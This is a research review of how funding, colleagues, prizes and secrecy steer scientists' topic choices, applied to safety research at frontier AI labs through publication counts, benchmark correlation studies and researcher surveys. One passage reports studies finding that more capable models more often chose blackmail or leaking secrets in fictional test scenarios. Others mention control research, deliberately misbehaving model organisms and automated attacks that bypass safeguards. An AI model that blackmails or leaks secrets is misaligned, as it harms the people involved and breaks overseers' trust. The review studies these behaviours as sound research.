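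Closeness to their previous work mattered far more to scientists than the size of the fund. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity to the advertised topic had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimated that a scientist would expect about $4 million in research funds to change topic by 30%. Changes of that size are common in the data, but $4 million is much more than the NIH awards under any of its usual grants.

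The exact figure depends on a statistical model of how scientists decide whether to compete, and Myers has expressed it in different ways. In an earlier abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), Myers estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", would cost an extra $1 million a year, which would have meant quadrupling the funds.

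Even a scientist who is bored with a topic might find it too expensive to leave, so the $4 million is not a measure of how much scientists like their topics. A biologist who changes topic may need new equipment, new skills and new staff, and must compete with people who have worked on the new one for years. Myers links the high cost to how specialised biomedical training has become.

Myers also tested how grants affect the scientists who win them. Some proposals of equal quality had different chances of winning because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget, which allowed a fair comparison of winners and losers. Winning a grant led scientists to publish more, and to publish work closer to what the NIH had asked for, but both effects faded after four to five years.

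That fading is not strong evidence against Brock and Durlauf's model of social influence, in which a temporary push can change a team's work permanently. A grant changes one scientist's work but not that of most colleagues, so it creates no new norm to sustain the change. A test of the model would have to change the work of most of a group at once.

### What happens when colleagues change

The Nazi government dismissed many scientists from German universities in 1933. Some departments lost far more people than others, for reasons unrelated to the research of those who stayed. Waldinger (2008), in *Peer Effects in Science*, used these differences to test whether scientists become less productive when they lose good colleagues. The data cover all the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938. In the published version, Waldinger found no evidence that colleagues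 in the same department affected one another's productivity, even when those colleagues were among the best in their subject.

Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* does report that professors' productivity depended strongly on the quality of their co-authors, wherever those co-authors worked. The quality of local faculty was also very important for PhD students, who did not yet have a professional network elsewhere.

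This is the best-known evidence against peer effects in science, but it concerns productivity rather than choice of topic. A physicist who lost every colleague they admired might have published just as many papers on a different subject. The dictatorship behind the dismissals also disrupted academic life in many other ways, so the results may not apply to ordinary departments.

Some of the dismissed chemists moved to the United States, and their arrival allowed a more direct test of how scientists influence the topics others work on. *German Jewish Emigrés and U.S. Invention*, by Moser, Voena and Waldinger, compares patents in the émigrés' research fields with patents in the fields of other German chemists. It finds that patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields. Because the émigrés might have chosen fields that were already about to grow, the paper also uses the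 fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, and again finds a substantial increase.

The increase came from researchers new to these fields, who were attracted by the émigrés' arrival. Inventors already working in them did not become more productive, much as Waldinger's German professors did not become less productive when they lost colleagues. The newcomers may have been taking the chance to learn new techniques rather than following a norm, since the émigrés brought knowledge that American chemists lacked.

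#### New neighbours in Paris

France banned asbestos from public buildings after a 1996 report on its link with cancer. The Jussieu campus in Paris, a large scientific and medical complex, was full of it. Removing it took five waves of lab moves over 17 years. Labs often had to leave at short notice and had little say in where they went, so many ended up beside people they had not chosen. In *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, Catalini (2018) compared how pairs of labs behaved before and after they became, or stopped being, neighbours.

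In Catalini's study, becoming neighbours made two labs 3.5 times as likely to collaborate. They also grew more alike in the topics they studied and the literature they cited. Labs separated by the moves kept collaborating about as much as before, but their topics drifted apart. Of all these studies, this one comes closest to showing that the people nearby can change what scientists work on. Neighbours' joint papers were also 1.36 times as likely to be among the most-cited quarter, but neighbours pursued more weak projects too.

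Catalini's explanation is that scientists have trouble finding suitable collaborators. The increase in joint research came mostly from pairs of labs that were otherwise unlikely to find each other. In a randomised experiment that Catalini cites, Boudreau and colleagues put scientists from one university in a room for 90 minutes to share information, which made them 75% more likely to apply for a grant together. Both results can be explained without approval from colleagues, since people can't work with someone whose research they have never heard of.

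The labs that moved apart are harder to explain this way, because their topics diverged even though they already knew each other and kept collaborating. Everyday contact must have influenced their topics in some way besides starting joint projects. It could have spread news about promising results, or a sense of which questions deserved attention, but Catalini's publication data can't distinguish between these. The data also don't show which of two neighbouring labs shifted its topics towards the other's.

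Personal accounts can sometimes fill this gap. Catalini quotes the economist Robert Solow, who had expected to make a career in statistics and econometrics before he got an office near fellow economist Paul Samuelson. Samuelson was so full of ideas, Solow said, that "it was impossible not to find my interests moving". Solow credited both the office's location and their friendship. Samuelson influenced Solow by changing what Solow enjoyed, so a survey that later asked Solow why he studied economics might have recorded only his enthusiasm.

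#### Fields that lose a star

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, studied how the early deaths of leading life scientists affected their fields. Early deaths are a better test of a star's influence than resignations, because they are rarely a response to events in the research, whereas a scientist may resign because the field is already in decline. After a star died, collaborators published less in the field, but people who had never collaborated with the star published more. An earlier version by Azoulay and colleagues put that increase at 8.6% on average across the fields of 452 scientists. The outsiders' articles drew on different earlier research and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

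Many of these outsiders had not previously been active in the field, though they were evidently able to contribute to it. Azoulay and colleagues point to intellectual, social and resource barriers that kept them out while the star was alive. Outsiders came in only where the remaining scientists were less hostile to outside ideas, so the star's friends could apparently keep a field closed after the star's death.

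Nobody orders life scientists to stay out of a rival's field, so this is good evidence that informal influence can limit what people study. It does not show which kind of influence is responsible, because a star's death can change who reviews papers and grants, who gets the money and whom younger scientists want to impress, all at once. The fall in collaborators' articles is also ambiguous, since they may have moved to other topics or simply produced less without their partner.

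### Topics that win prizes

Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, asked whether prestige draws scientists to a topic. They collected data on nearly all recognised scientific prizes worldwide and more than 11,000 topics in 19 disciplines. They then matched each prizewinning topic with five others that had grown in the same way over the previous decade (Physics World, *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon finds study*). If the prizewinning topic then grew faster than the other five, the prize might be the reason.

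Jin and colleagues found that five to ten years after a prize, the winning topics were producing 40% more papers than their matches. These topics had also gained 37% more newcomers and 47% more star scientists, and had kept 55% more of the people already there. The newcomers show that prizewinning topics were attracting people who could have studied something else. The number of papers alone could not show this, because the same scientists might have been working harder.

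Funding does not seem to explain the growth of research areas that win prizes. Jin and colleagues checked NIH funding and found no sign that it was related, according to Times Higher Education's *Research areas that win science prizes ‘see 40 per cent growth’*. The NIH is one American funder of biomedical research, so this check provides little evidence about physics or mathematics.

The main weakness is that expert committees don't award prizes at random. They may recognise that a topic is about to grow quickly before the growth appears in the data, and matching topics on their past cannot rule this out. Scientists who follow a prize may also be treating it as expert advice about where the next discoveries are. Prizes for recent research had larger effects, which fits this explanation, since older work is a weaker guide to what will succeed next.

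Prizes that came with money also had larger effects, even though the money goes to the winner and doesn't fund people who join the topic later. A large cash award may make a prize more prestigious, or richer committees may be better at picking topics. Jin and colleagues' comparison doesn't rule out either explanation.

### How far these findings apply to frontier labs

None of these studies includes a frontier lab. There appears to be no randomised or natural experiment from 2025 or 2026 on how AI researchers choose their projects, and no exact replication of the main studies above. The closest work either supports part of an earlier finding, as Boudreau's experiment does for Catalini's, or qualifies it, as Sauermann and Roach's surveys do for Stern's. Whether the findings apply to AI labs is therefore a matter of judgement, and the answer differs between studies.

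#### Pay

Researchers at frontier labs may still care about interesting work, even though the labs pay far more than universities do. Stern's comparison across people illustrates that the most sought-after scientists can have both high pay and freedom. Someone who is already rich also gives up less by refusing more money, so a bonus might influence a senior AI researcher less than a biologist looking for a first long-term job. Technology PhDs do accept lower pay for work they enjoy. Roach and Sauermann followed more than 2,000 of them for nearly a decade and found that the ablest who joined startups earned roughly 20% less, according to ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job*.

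Labs and universities differ in their people as well as their pay. Labs recruit from the group that, in Sauermann and Roach's surveys, cared less about publishing and more about resources. Boudou, who studied PhDs in both sectors, found that their productivity in academia correlated only moderately with their productivity in industry (0.28). Those who were more productive in industry needed a smaller pay premium to work there. Professors may therefore be a poor guide to what a lab's best researchers want, even when those researchers first arrive.

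#### Compute

The funds in Myers's study paid for research rather than salaries, so the closest equivalent in an AI lab is an offer of compute. Changing topic is probably easier in AI than in biomedicine. Mark Chen says newcomers to AI catch up quickly, and a researcher who moves from interpretability to training methods can keep using many of the same tools. If switching is that easy, a little admiration from colleagues could lead more people to switch than it would in biomedicine. A researcher's choice to stay on an unfashionable safety problem would also be better evidence of their preferences, because a lack of other skills would be a weaker explanation.

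A topic that wins a prize can grow in universities because thousands of scientists are free to take it up. But in AI labs, managers control the compute, and people who prefer industry care more than others about resources. A newly admired topic that needs large experiments cannot grow much in a lab unless an executive supplies the chips.

The same control makes departures from labs less useful as evidence than the deaths of star life scientists. Noam Shazeer left Google after one of his teams lost compute, so a later change in that team's topics could have come from either his departure or the loss of compute.

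#### Secrecy

Secret work cannot win a public prize, so the kind of prestige that Jin and colleagues studied should have less influence on researchers whose results stay inside the company. Other rewards may take its place. Sauermann and Roach suggested, in what they called very preliminary conjectures, that scientists who publish mainly for recognition might turn to patents instead as colleagues came to respect commercial achievements. Nobody has tested this in AI labs, but contributing to a celebrated model could serve the same purpose there. Secrecy would then push researchers who want recognition towards capability-adjacent work, because a safety result that never reaches a product would earn them no credit outside the company or from a product launch.

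Secrecy could also make neighbours more influential. Catalini expected proximity to matter less for scientists who read the same journals and go to the same conferences, since they can find each other anyway. Where labs publish little and restrict who knows about a project, researchers may hear of it only from the people who sit near them. But safety and capabilities researchers in one company often know each other already, and the Paris labs that were easiest to introduce to each other gained least from becoming neighbours.

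Waldinger's results suggest looking first at newcomers, because PhD students depended on their departments, while established professors had contacts elsewhere and did not. A lab recruit who is not allowed to discuss current work with outsiders has even fewer people to learn from than a PhD student.

#### Direction

Like the formal models, these studies do not by themselves predict a drift towards capabilities. Neighbouring labs in Paris became more alike, which in a company could mean that capabilities researchers became more interested in safety. The émigré chemists drew Americans into whatever fields the émigrés knew. To expect that drift, we would also need to know that lab researchers admire or enjoy capabilities work most, which studies of chemists and biologists cannot show.

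Labs are well placed to collect better evidence. A lab that moves offices could compare the projects of new neighbours before and after the move, as Catalini did. It would also have the proposals that people drafted and dropped, which never appear in publication records and might show which team had shifted its research interests towards the other's.

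## What labs' publications and benchmarks show

Outsiders rarely see how a frontier lab chooses its projects, but they can read its papers. If informal influence has pulled safety teams toward work that also makes models more capable, a growing share of their papers should cover such work. Several studies have sorted safety papers by topic. Others have examined the benchmarks that safety researchers compete on, to see whether a better score means a safer model or just a more capable one.

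### Inferring an agenda from papers

To study labs' publications, researchers first have to decide which papers belong to which lab. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers papers from the websites of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, plus others whose first author worked at one of them. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) splits credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counts as half an OpenAI paper.

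Researchers then pick out the safety papers and sort them by topic, usually from titles and abstracts. Delaney and colleagues did this by hand and used a language model as a check. Strauss and colleagues searched for words such as "alignment" and "bias", then used an OpenAI model to confirm which papers were about safety or reliability and assign each to one of eight categories. They did the same for papers from six American universities, whose researchers have no product to sell.

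Keyword searches can miss relevant work. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on the risks of AI systems interacting with one another, although DeepMind has a team that studies such interactions. One of the team's projects, a set of tests for cooperation between AI agents, is called "Melting Pot", a title that contains none of the search terms Delaney and colleagues used.

Misclassified papers can also skew measures of what companies research. Strauss and colleagues meant to count sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, among the risks that appear after a product's release. Their classifier put several sycophancy papers under alignment instead, which made companies look more interested in alignment and less interested in how products affect people.

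The choice of categories matters even more for capability-adjacent work, which neither study counted. But Delaney and colleagues described how research on each topic might make a company's AI more useful, so their 80 papers can illustrate this.

| Topic | Papers | Possible benefit to the product |
|---|---|---|
| Training with human feedback | 31 | More helpful answers |
| Interpretability | 19 | Indirect, through a better understanding of models |
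| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 | Use in settings where failure is costly |
| Tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour | 9 | Indirect, through lessons about making models more capable |
| Honesty | 3 | More reliable answers |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Possibly negative |
| Other topics | 5 | Little or none |

Whether most of the labs' safety research is capability-adjacent depends on what counts as capability-adjacent. If only work on human feedback counts, the share is 31 of 80 papers, or 39%. Adding robustness and honesty, which also have fairly direct benefits, raises it to 55%, and including work with indirect benefits raises it to 90%. Even 39% may be too high, because the human-feedback papers include early work on scalable oversight that no product could use yet.

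### Where the labs' safety papers concentrate

Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178 concerned safety or reliability. After they split the authorship, safety made up 16% of papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and 12% of those from the universities. The companies' safety papers increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Work on ethics and bias declined at the companies but continued at the universities.

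Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' papers dealt with any of them, so the need to sell products cannot explain most of the neglect.

Commercial interest fits some of the differences between subjects better. For every 1,000 papers on generative AI, the companies published about 16 on hallucinations, coding errors and other inaccuracies, and the universities about 8. On misinformation, the companies published about 5 and the universities about 15. Inaccurate answers make a product harder to sell, whereas a study of how the product spreads misinformation could embarrass the company that made it. The companies also published less on medicine, about 6 papers per 1,000 against 15, but this could be because universities have medical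 schools.

These comparisons rest on small numbers: the companies' rate of 5 misinformation papers per 1,000 amounts to 8 papers. They also reflect Google more than the other companies, because Google wrote over 60% of the companies' generative AI papers, while OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote about 4%.

Papers from companies averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for papers from universities. In safety research, the companies' lead came mainly from papers on alignment and testing, so a researcher who wants recognition has a reason to choose those topics. However, other researchers may cite a paper because they use the company's model, whatever they think of the topic. The data also apparently left out an OpenAI paper on training with human feedback that had about 13,000 citations.

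Strauss and colleagues blame the concentration on commercial incentives and on an "x-risk" ideology, a preoccupation with unlikely but catastrophic dangers from AI. Work on human feedback fits both explanations, since it makes products more helpful and can also seem like a step towards controlling powerful AI. Research on catastrophic risks that has no commercial use would better distinguish the two explanations. Delaney and colleagues found little of it between January 2022 and July 2024. The three labs published three papers on power-seeking and one on "model organisms", simple AI systems researchers deliberately build to misbehave. They published none on *control*, which is research on keeping a model from doing damage even if it has harmful goals.

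This does not clearly favour the commercial explanation. A researcher who sincerely feared catastrophe could have decided to wait, because control was a very new idea and models were not yet capable enough to seek power in worrying ways.

Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company would gain from each topic in reputation, compliance with regulation and usefulness. They expected companies to remain reluctant to study three topics. Research on model organisms could alarm the public, invite regulation and show that a company knew its product might be unsafe. When AI systems interact with each other, it is unclear who is to blame for an accident. Safety by design, the search for fundamentally safer kinds of AI, might take many years and produce less capable systems.

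Delaney and colleagues leave out what employees and founders value, because they could not tell how such values would affect the choice of topic. Yet Anthropic researchers pioneered model organisms despite poor incentives, and Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, whose commercial benefits are indirect. Delaney and colleagues suggest that the interpretability papers may reflect Anthropic's particular values and history. Those could include researcher enthusiasm or a peer norm, but also a founder's decision or sincere belief.

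*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) is a larger and more recent count that covers the whole field but doesn't separate labs from universities. It used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Its main question was whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black communities. It also found that safety's share of all papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%. Interpretability made up 35% of the safety papers, attempts to provoke bad behaviour from models 19%, and alignment training 18%. Only 28 safety papers (1.3%) covered control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risks.

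Catastrophic risks that companies had little commercial reason to study were rare topics across the field. University researchers may also struggle to do such work without access to the best models, or to get it past conference reviewers. A count of conference papers would miss any tests for dangerous abilities that labs report in the documents they release with a model.

A rough comparison suggests that the labs lean towards the topic with the clearest product benefit. Human feedback and scalable oversight together made up 39% of the labs' papers in Delaney and colleagues' data, while the closest categories in Silva's data add up to 23%. Interpretability made up 24% of the labs' papers, compared with 35% in Silva's data. The two studies used different definitions and periods, so the real gaps could easily be smaller or larger.

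Definitions can change which safety topic ranks first. *Brainrot* (2026) examined generative AI research at several of the same conferences and found that the leading safety topics were information hazards, and discrimination and hate speech. Silva classified most work on discrimination as ethics, which removed it from the safety ranking. Silva calls these definitions a design choice and adopted the narrow one that frontier labs use.

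### How benchmarks came to bring prestige

About 94% of the safety papers in Silva's count relied on automated metrics, while about 1% studied people. Researchers usually apply such metrics to a benchmark, a standard set of problems that anyone can use to compare models. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a typical benchmark has a prediction task, training and test data, a score, and a public leaderboard. DARPA, the American military's research agency, had the money and authority to make benchmarking the normal way of doing AI research. A funder's requirement became a peer norm, as a manager's order can in Brock and Durlauf's model. Researchers may also have kept using benchmarks because they were useful.

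*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), by Abeba Birhane and colleagues, examines what the field has come to value. They read the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*. Performance was the most common value, appearing in 87% of the papers, according to *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022), which cites an early version of the study. Birhane argues in her thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), that even values that seem technical, such as accuracy, are not politically neutral.

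The most cited papers are better evidence of what researchers admire than of what most of them do. But a paper may mention performance because its authors care about it, because reviewers expect it, or because a better score is the easiest result to explain. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extended this kind of analysis to more of computer science. It left for future work whether stated values correlate with citations, funding or seniority. Testing this would help show whether prestige affects those values.

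The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson (2024) argue that benchmarks narrowed the field into an "epistemic monoculture", a phrase *Position* (2026) also uses in arguing against judging research by leaderboards. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks, reliably scores higher when researchers use more data and computing power. Several rival approaches faded quickly after deep learning took off around 2014. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes Koch and Peterson's explanation that when only record accuracy earns "high-status publications", the safest choice is to make small improvements to proven methods.

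Benchmarks had earlier helped deep learning overcome its low prestige. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls a lot of stigma around the field. Minds began to change after striking results on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that the whole community understood. A strong public score on a benchmark that researchers already respect can therefore keep them from dismissing an unpopular idea.

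In Holmström and Milgrom's model, visible success draws effort away from work that is harder to measure. A popular benchmark offers safety researchers this kind of success. Whether this leads to capability-adjacent work depends on what the benchmark measures.

### Testing whether a safety benchmark tracks capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) devised a test for this in *Safetywashing*, whose title refers to presenting capability improvements as progress on safety. They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then rescaled each benchmark's scores to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores would not dominate the others.

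They then combined the scores into one number for each model. If z₁ to z₁₂ are a model's rescaled scores, its capability score is

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

The weights, w₁ to w₁₂, come from principal component analysis, which chooses the weights that spread the models' combined scores out as much as possible, subject to the squares of the weights adding up to 1. A single score works well only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others. They mostly did, since the single score captured about 71% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks.

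Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. They used Spearman's correlation, which for n models without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them have moved by one place, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, and exactly opposite rankings give −1.

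The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average. A safety benchmark with a similar correlation to the capability score therefore resembles another capability benchmark. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.4 as low, and they reversed some scores so that a higher number always meant a safer model.

| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
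|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| GCG | Resists computer-generated attempts to bypass its safeguards | −0.28 |
| Sycophancy | Does not echo the user's opinions | −0.67 |
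| WMDP (cybersecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −0.86 |

About half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. Sycophancy and WMDP scores had strong negative correlations with capability, so more capable models tended to be less safe by those measures. For WMDP this is almost true by definition, since it counts a kind of knowledge as dangerous.

The strongest and weakest correlations both came from tests that compared image-recognition models' safety scores with their accuracy. Both tests measured *calibration*, or whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The correlation was above 0.98 with the Brier score, because that score also rewards accuracy, but only 0.15 with a measure that isolates the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. A researcher could therefore switch from a safety problem to something close to a capability problem by changing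 the metric, without changing the stated topic.

Ren and colleagues say that early research on how well models cope with corrupted images proposed metrics that corrected for general capability, but that later researchers gradually moved away from them. Ren and colleagues also criticise Google DeepMind for citing, as evidence of safety, a part of the bias benchmark BBQ that the benchmark's creators had included only for comparison. Scores on that part had a correlation of 0.77 with capability.

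#### Can a correlated benchmark still matter?

A property can improve with capability and still be important for safety. A medical chatbot that repeats fewer misconceptions will harm fewer patients, even if it improved only because it became larger. Ren and colleagues accept that capability can bring such benefits, but argue that companies will make models more capable anyway, so safety researchers should work on problems that will remain. This argument holds only if the problems that correlate with capability shrink far enough and soon enough. Spearman's correlation cannot show whether they will, because it compares ranks and would be just as high if even the best model were dangerous.

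The test also compares different models, whereas a safety researcher often tries to improve one model. A training method could make a model more truthful without making it better at mathematics, even if the two abilities usually rise together. The companies that spend most on computing power may also do the most safety training, which would make capability and safety scores correlate even though they have separate causes. Ren and colleagues considered asking researchers to hold the model constant, but thought people would ignore this rule once a benchmark became popular.

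This disagreement matters most for scalable oversight. Researchers in that field often use QuALITY and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions with a correlation of 0.78. They need questions whose answers a supervisor cannot easily check, so they choose ones that only capable models answer well. They can then test whether a supervision method helps a weaker judge find the right answer. Ren and colleagues object that many of these methods end up as ways of getting better answers, and that existing tests do not isolate any separate gain in safety. To settle the matter, an experiment would have to show that a method catches errors or deception that would still go undetected if a more capable model were used without it.

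A high correlation does not explain why a team chose a benchmark. Ren and colleagues suggest that people often accept work as safety research because it comes from a safety team or a famous safety researcher, which would be a peer norm. They add that scalable oversight caught on among Google DeepMind and Anthropic researchers in the effective altruism movement, which has long been concerned with AI risk, but that it drew little interest elsewhere. They give no measurements to support either claim, and people in the same movement may share beliefs without imitating one another.

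#### Later tests

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, collected scores from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour did not agree more with benchmarks of the same label than with those of different labels. Model rankings on these safety benchmarks correlated more strongly, and sometimes negatively, with rankings on capability benchmarks than with one another. BBQ's accuracy score tracked reasoning more closely than it tracked other measures of bias, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

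Refusal tests were an exception. Models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse harmless ones, and neither tendency seemed to track general capability. A team working on when a model should refuse can therefore make progress that a capability score would not measure.

Desai and colleagues also found that a benchmark's format can matter more than its subject. Two benchmarks tend to rank models similarly when an AI judge marks the answers to both, even if one tests refusal and the other reasoning. So some of the correlations in Ren and colleagues' study could reflect how researchers tested the models. But weak agreement between two safety benchmarks does not prove that either is bad, because safety may have many parts.

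Results from a few models can also be misleading. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied benchmarks for AI agents, including one in which a model judges whether an agent's recorded actions were safe. The main score on that benchmark had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation between MMLU and how well a model recognised safe actions was only 0.16, but it had been 0.85 with the first nine models they studied.

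More capable models also seemed more likely to choose to blackmail someone or leak secrets in fictional scenarios. Across 21 models, the correlation between capability and avoiding such behaviour was −0.44, but it weakened to −0.16 when Wang and colleagues expanded the sample to 40. Anyone who claims that a safety benchmark is really a capability benchmark should therefore state which score and which models they used.

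### What publications cannot show

Papers show only the research that a lab chooses to publish. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons for holding back safety research. Publishing a defence may help attackers defeat it, and publishing a method that also makes models more capable may help competitors or foreign governments. Sometimes researchers don't want to spend time writing a paper.

These reasons affect some topics more than others. Suppose a lab completes ten interpretability projects and ten projects on human feedback. It publishes eight of the interpretability projects, which reveal little that a rival could sell, but only two of the others. Outsiders would conclude that the lab devoted 80% of this work to interpretability, when the true figure was 50%. If labs are especially likely to withhold capability-adjacent results, people who rely on their papers will underestimate any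 drift towards such work. But labs may also withhold research on defences against misuse, which would make their safety work look narrower than it is.

A topic can also disappear from a lab's papers because its researchers lost compute or permission to publish, rather than interest. Strauss and colleagues found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's publications between 2023 and 2024. They mention reports that the company was withholding research for competitive reasons, as well as its shift from pure research towards developing Gemini. Publications from several universities in their data also fell, so secrecy probably doesn't explain the whole decline.

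Even a complete set of papers would not show how each project began. An interpretability paper looks the same whether its author had wanted to study the question for years, took it on because colleagues admired such work, or was assigned it. The stated motivation reveals little about this, because authors write it for reviewers and readers after the work is done. If the company has to approve the paper, managers may also have influenced the wording.

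Publication data could reveal more than these studies have drawn from them. Strauss and colleagues note that researchers constantly move between universities and company labs, so a study could compare what the same people published before and after a move. If they worked on human feedback before joining a lab, the lab's concentration on it would look more like a selection effect. If they changed topic soon after arriving, the lab probably influenced them, though only interviews or internal records could show whether the influence came from managers or colleagues.

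## Surveys, interviews and fieldwork among AI researchers

Researchers have to be asked what they would rather have worked on, or what they thought their colleagues would admire. Since 2022, surveys and interviews have reached several hundred AI researchers, including some at frontier labs. Few questions were about how researchers chose projects, so most answers concern beliefs and reputations that might influence those choices.

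### What researchers think their colleagues believe

In May and June 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues ran the NLP Community Metasurvey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops software for handling human language, including language models. Their report, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), covers 327 people who had each published at least two papers at the field's main conferences in the previous three years. They were about 5% of those who qualified.

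Respondents read statements on controversial subjects and said whether they agreed, with no neutral option. They also predicted what share of the field would agree, choosing one of five ranges (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). Michael and colleagues averaged these predictions, counting each range as its midpoint, and compared the average with the actual level of agreement. The largest gap was on scaling, or improving models by training them with more data and computing power.

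| Statement | Average prediction | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 53% | 82% |
| NLP focuses too much on benchmark scores | 65% | 88% |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 47% | 25% |
| NLP focuses too much on scaling up models | 58% | 72% |
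| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 49% | 51% |

Respondents were more sceptical of scaling and benchmarks than they thought their colleagues were. They also valued neighbouring fields such as cognitive science more than they thought their colleagues did. But they estimated their colleagues' views well on some disputes, such as whether a language model could understand language.

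Gaps like these can sustain pluralistic ignorance. A PhD student might doubt that larger models will solve everything. But conference talks and social media are full of larger models, so the student assumes that nearly everyone else is convinced, keeps quiet and joins a scaling project. The next student then takes the resulting paper as further evidence that everyone is convinced. This can continue even if none of them believes in scaling, as long as each thinks the others do. Michael and colleagues similarly warn that a junior researcher may avoid an important topic because the community does not seem to value it.

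The averages do not show how many people shared the same mistake. Someone who picked among the five ranges at random would predict 50% on average. The average prediction for scaling, 47%, is close to that, and individual predictions varied widely, so many respondents may not have known what their colleagues thought. The result for neighbouring sciences is better evidence of a shared error. Only 11% of respondents picked the correct range, 80–100%, whereas random guessing would have put 20% there. Part of that shortfall may come from unsure respondents avoiding the extreme answers.

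The sample leaned towards American academics, and 37% of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter, where the most prominent opinions may not be the most widely held. Only 22% worked in industry. They were less keen on neighbouring sciences than the academics (68% agreed, against 85%), but their level of agreement was still higher than the average prediction for the whole field.

The survey shows that researchers held false beliefs about their colleagues' views, but not that anyone changed their research because of them. Many researchers wanted more work that draws on neighbouring sciences, yet little was done. Michael and colleagues suggest this may also be because few researchers know how to get useful results that way. The survey closed months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its opinion figures are out of date. It is still good evidence that AI researchers can misjudge opinion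 in their own field, and in 2022 they did so in a direction that favoured capabilities research.

### Safety researchers on capability-adjacent work

Alignment researchers seem to have made the opposite mistake. In spring 2024, AE Studio, a for-profit company that does its own alignment research, surveyed about 125 of them. They rated statements as descriptions of their own views, and later rated the same statements as descriptions of what the alignment community believes. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that they generally disagreed that people should avoid alignment research that has some chance of advancing capabilities. They also disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. Yet they predicted that the community would see the two as incompatible.

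If researchers overestimate how much their colleagues disapprove of capability-adjacent work, fear of disapproval should hold them back from it. Pluralistic ignorance would then slow a drift towards capabilities instead of causing one, and telling researchers what their colleagues think could speed up the drift. Correcting mistaken beliefs within a safety team could therefore move the team either towards capabilities work or away from it.

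The answers do not show why respondents were so tolerant. AE Studio suspects they thought capabilities research was moving too fast for alignment work to add much to it. That belief would be sincere, but also convenient for anyone who already wanted to do capability-adjacent work. More than 60% of respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, so they were not simply enthusiasts for more powerful AI. The statements were also easy to reject, because a researcher can deny that the two goals are mutually exclusive and still think that most projects serving both do more harm than good. Two respondents complained that the wording was unclear.

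AE Studio recruited almost all its respondents through posts on two forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. One researcher who abandoned the survey partway commented that those who finished it were probably more junior and less involved in the field. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing that work for more than a year. Respondents included people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, but also many at small organisations. A researcher at a small non-profit could reasonably think that "the community" disapproves of capability-adjacent work even if people at a frontier lab don't disapprove of it.

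### Which safety work researchers rate highly

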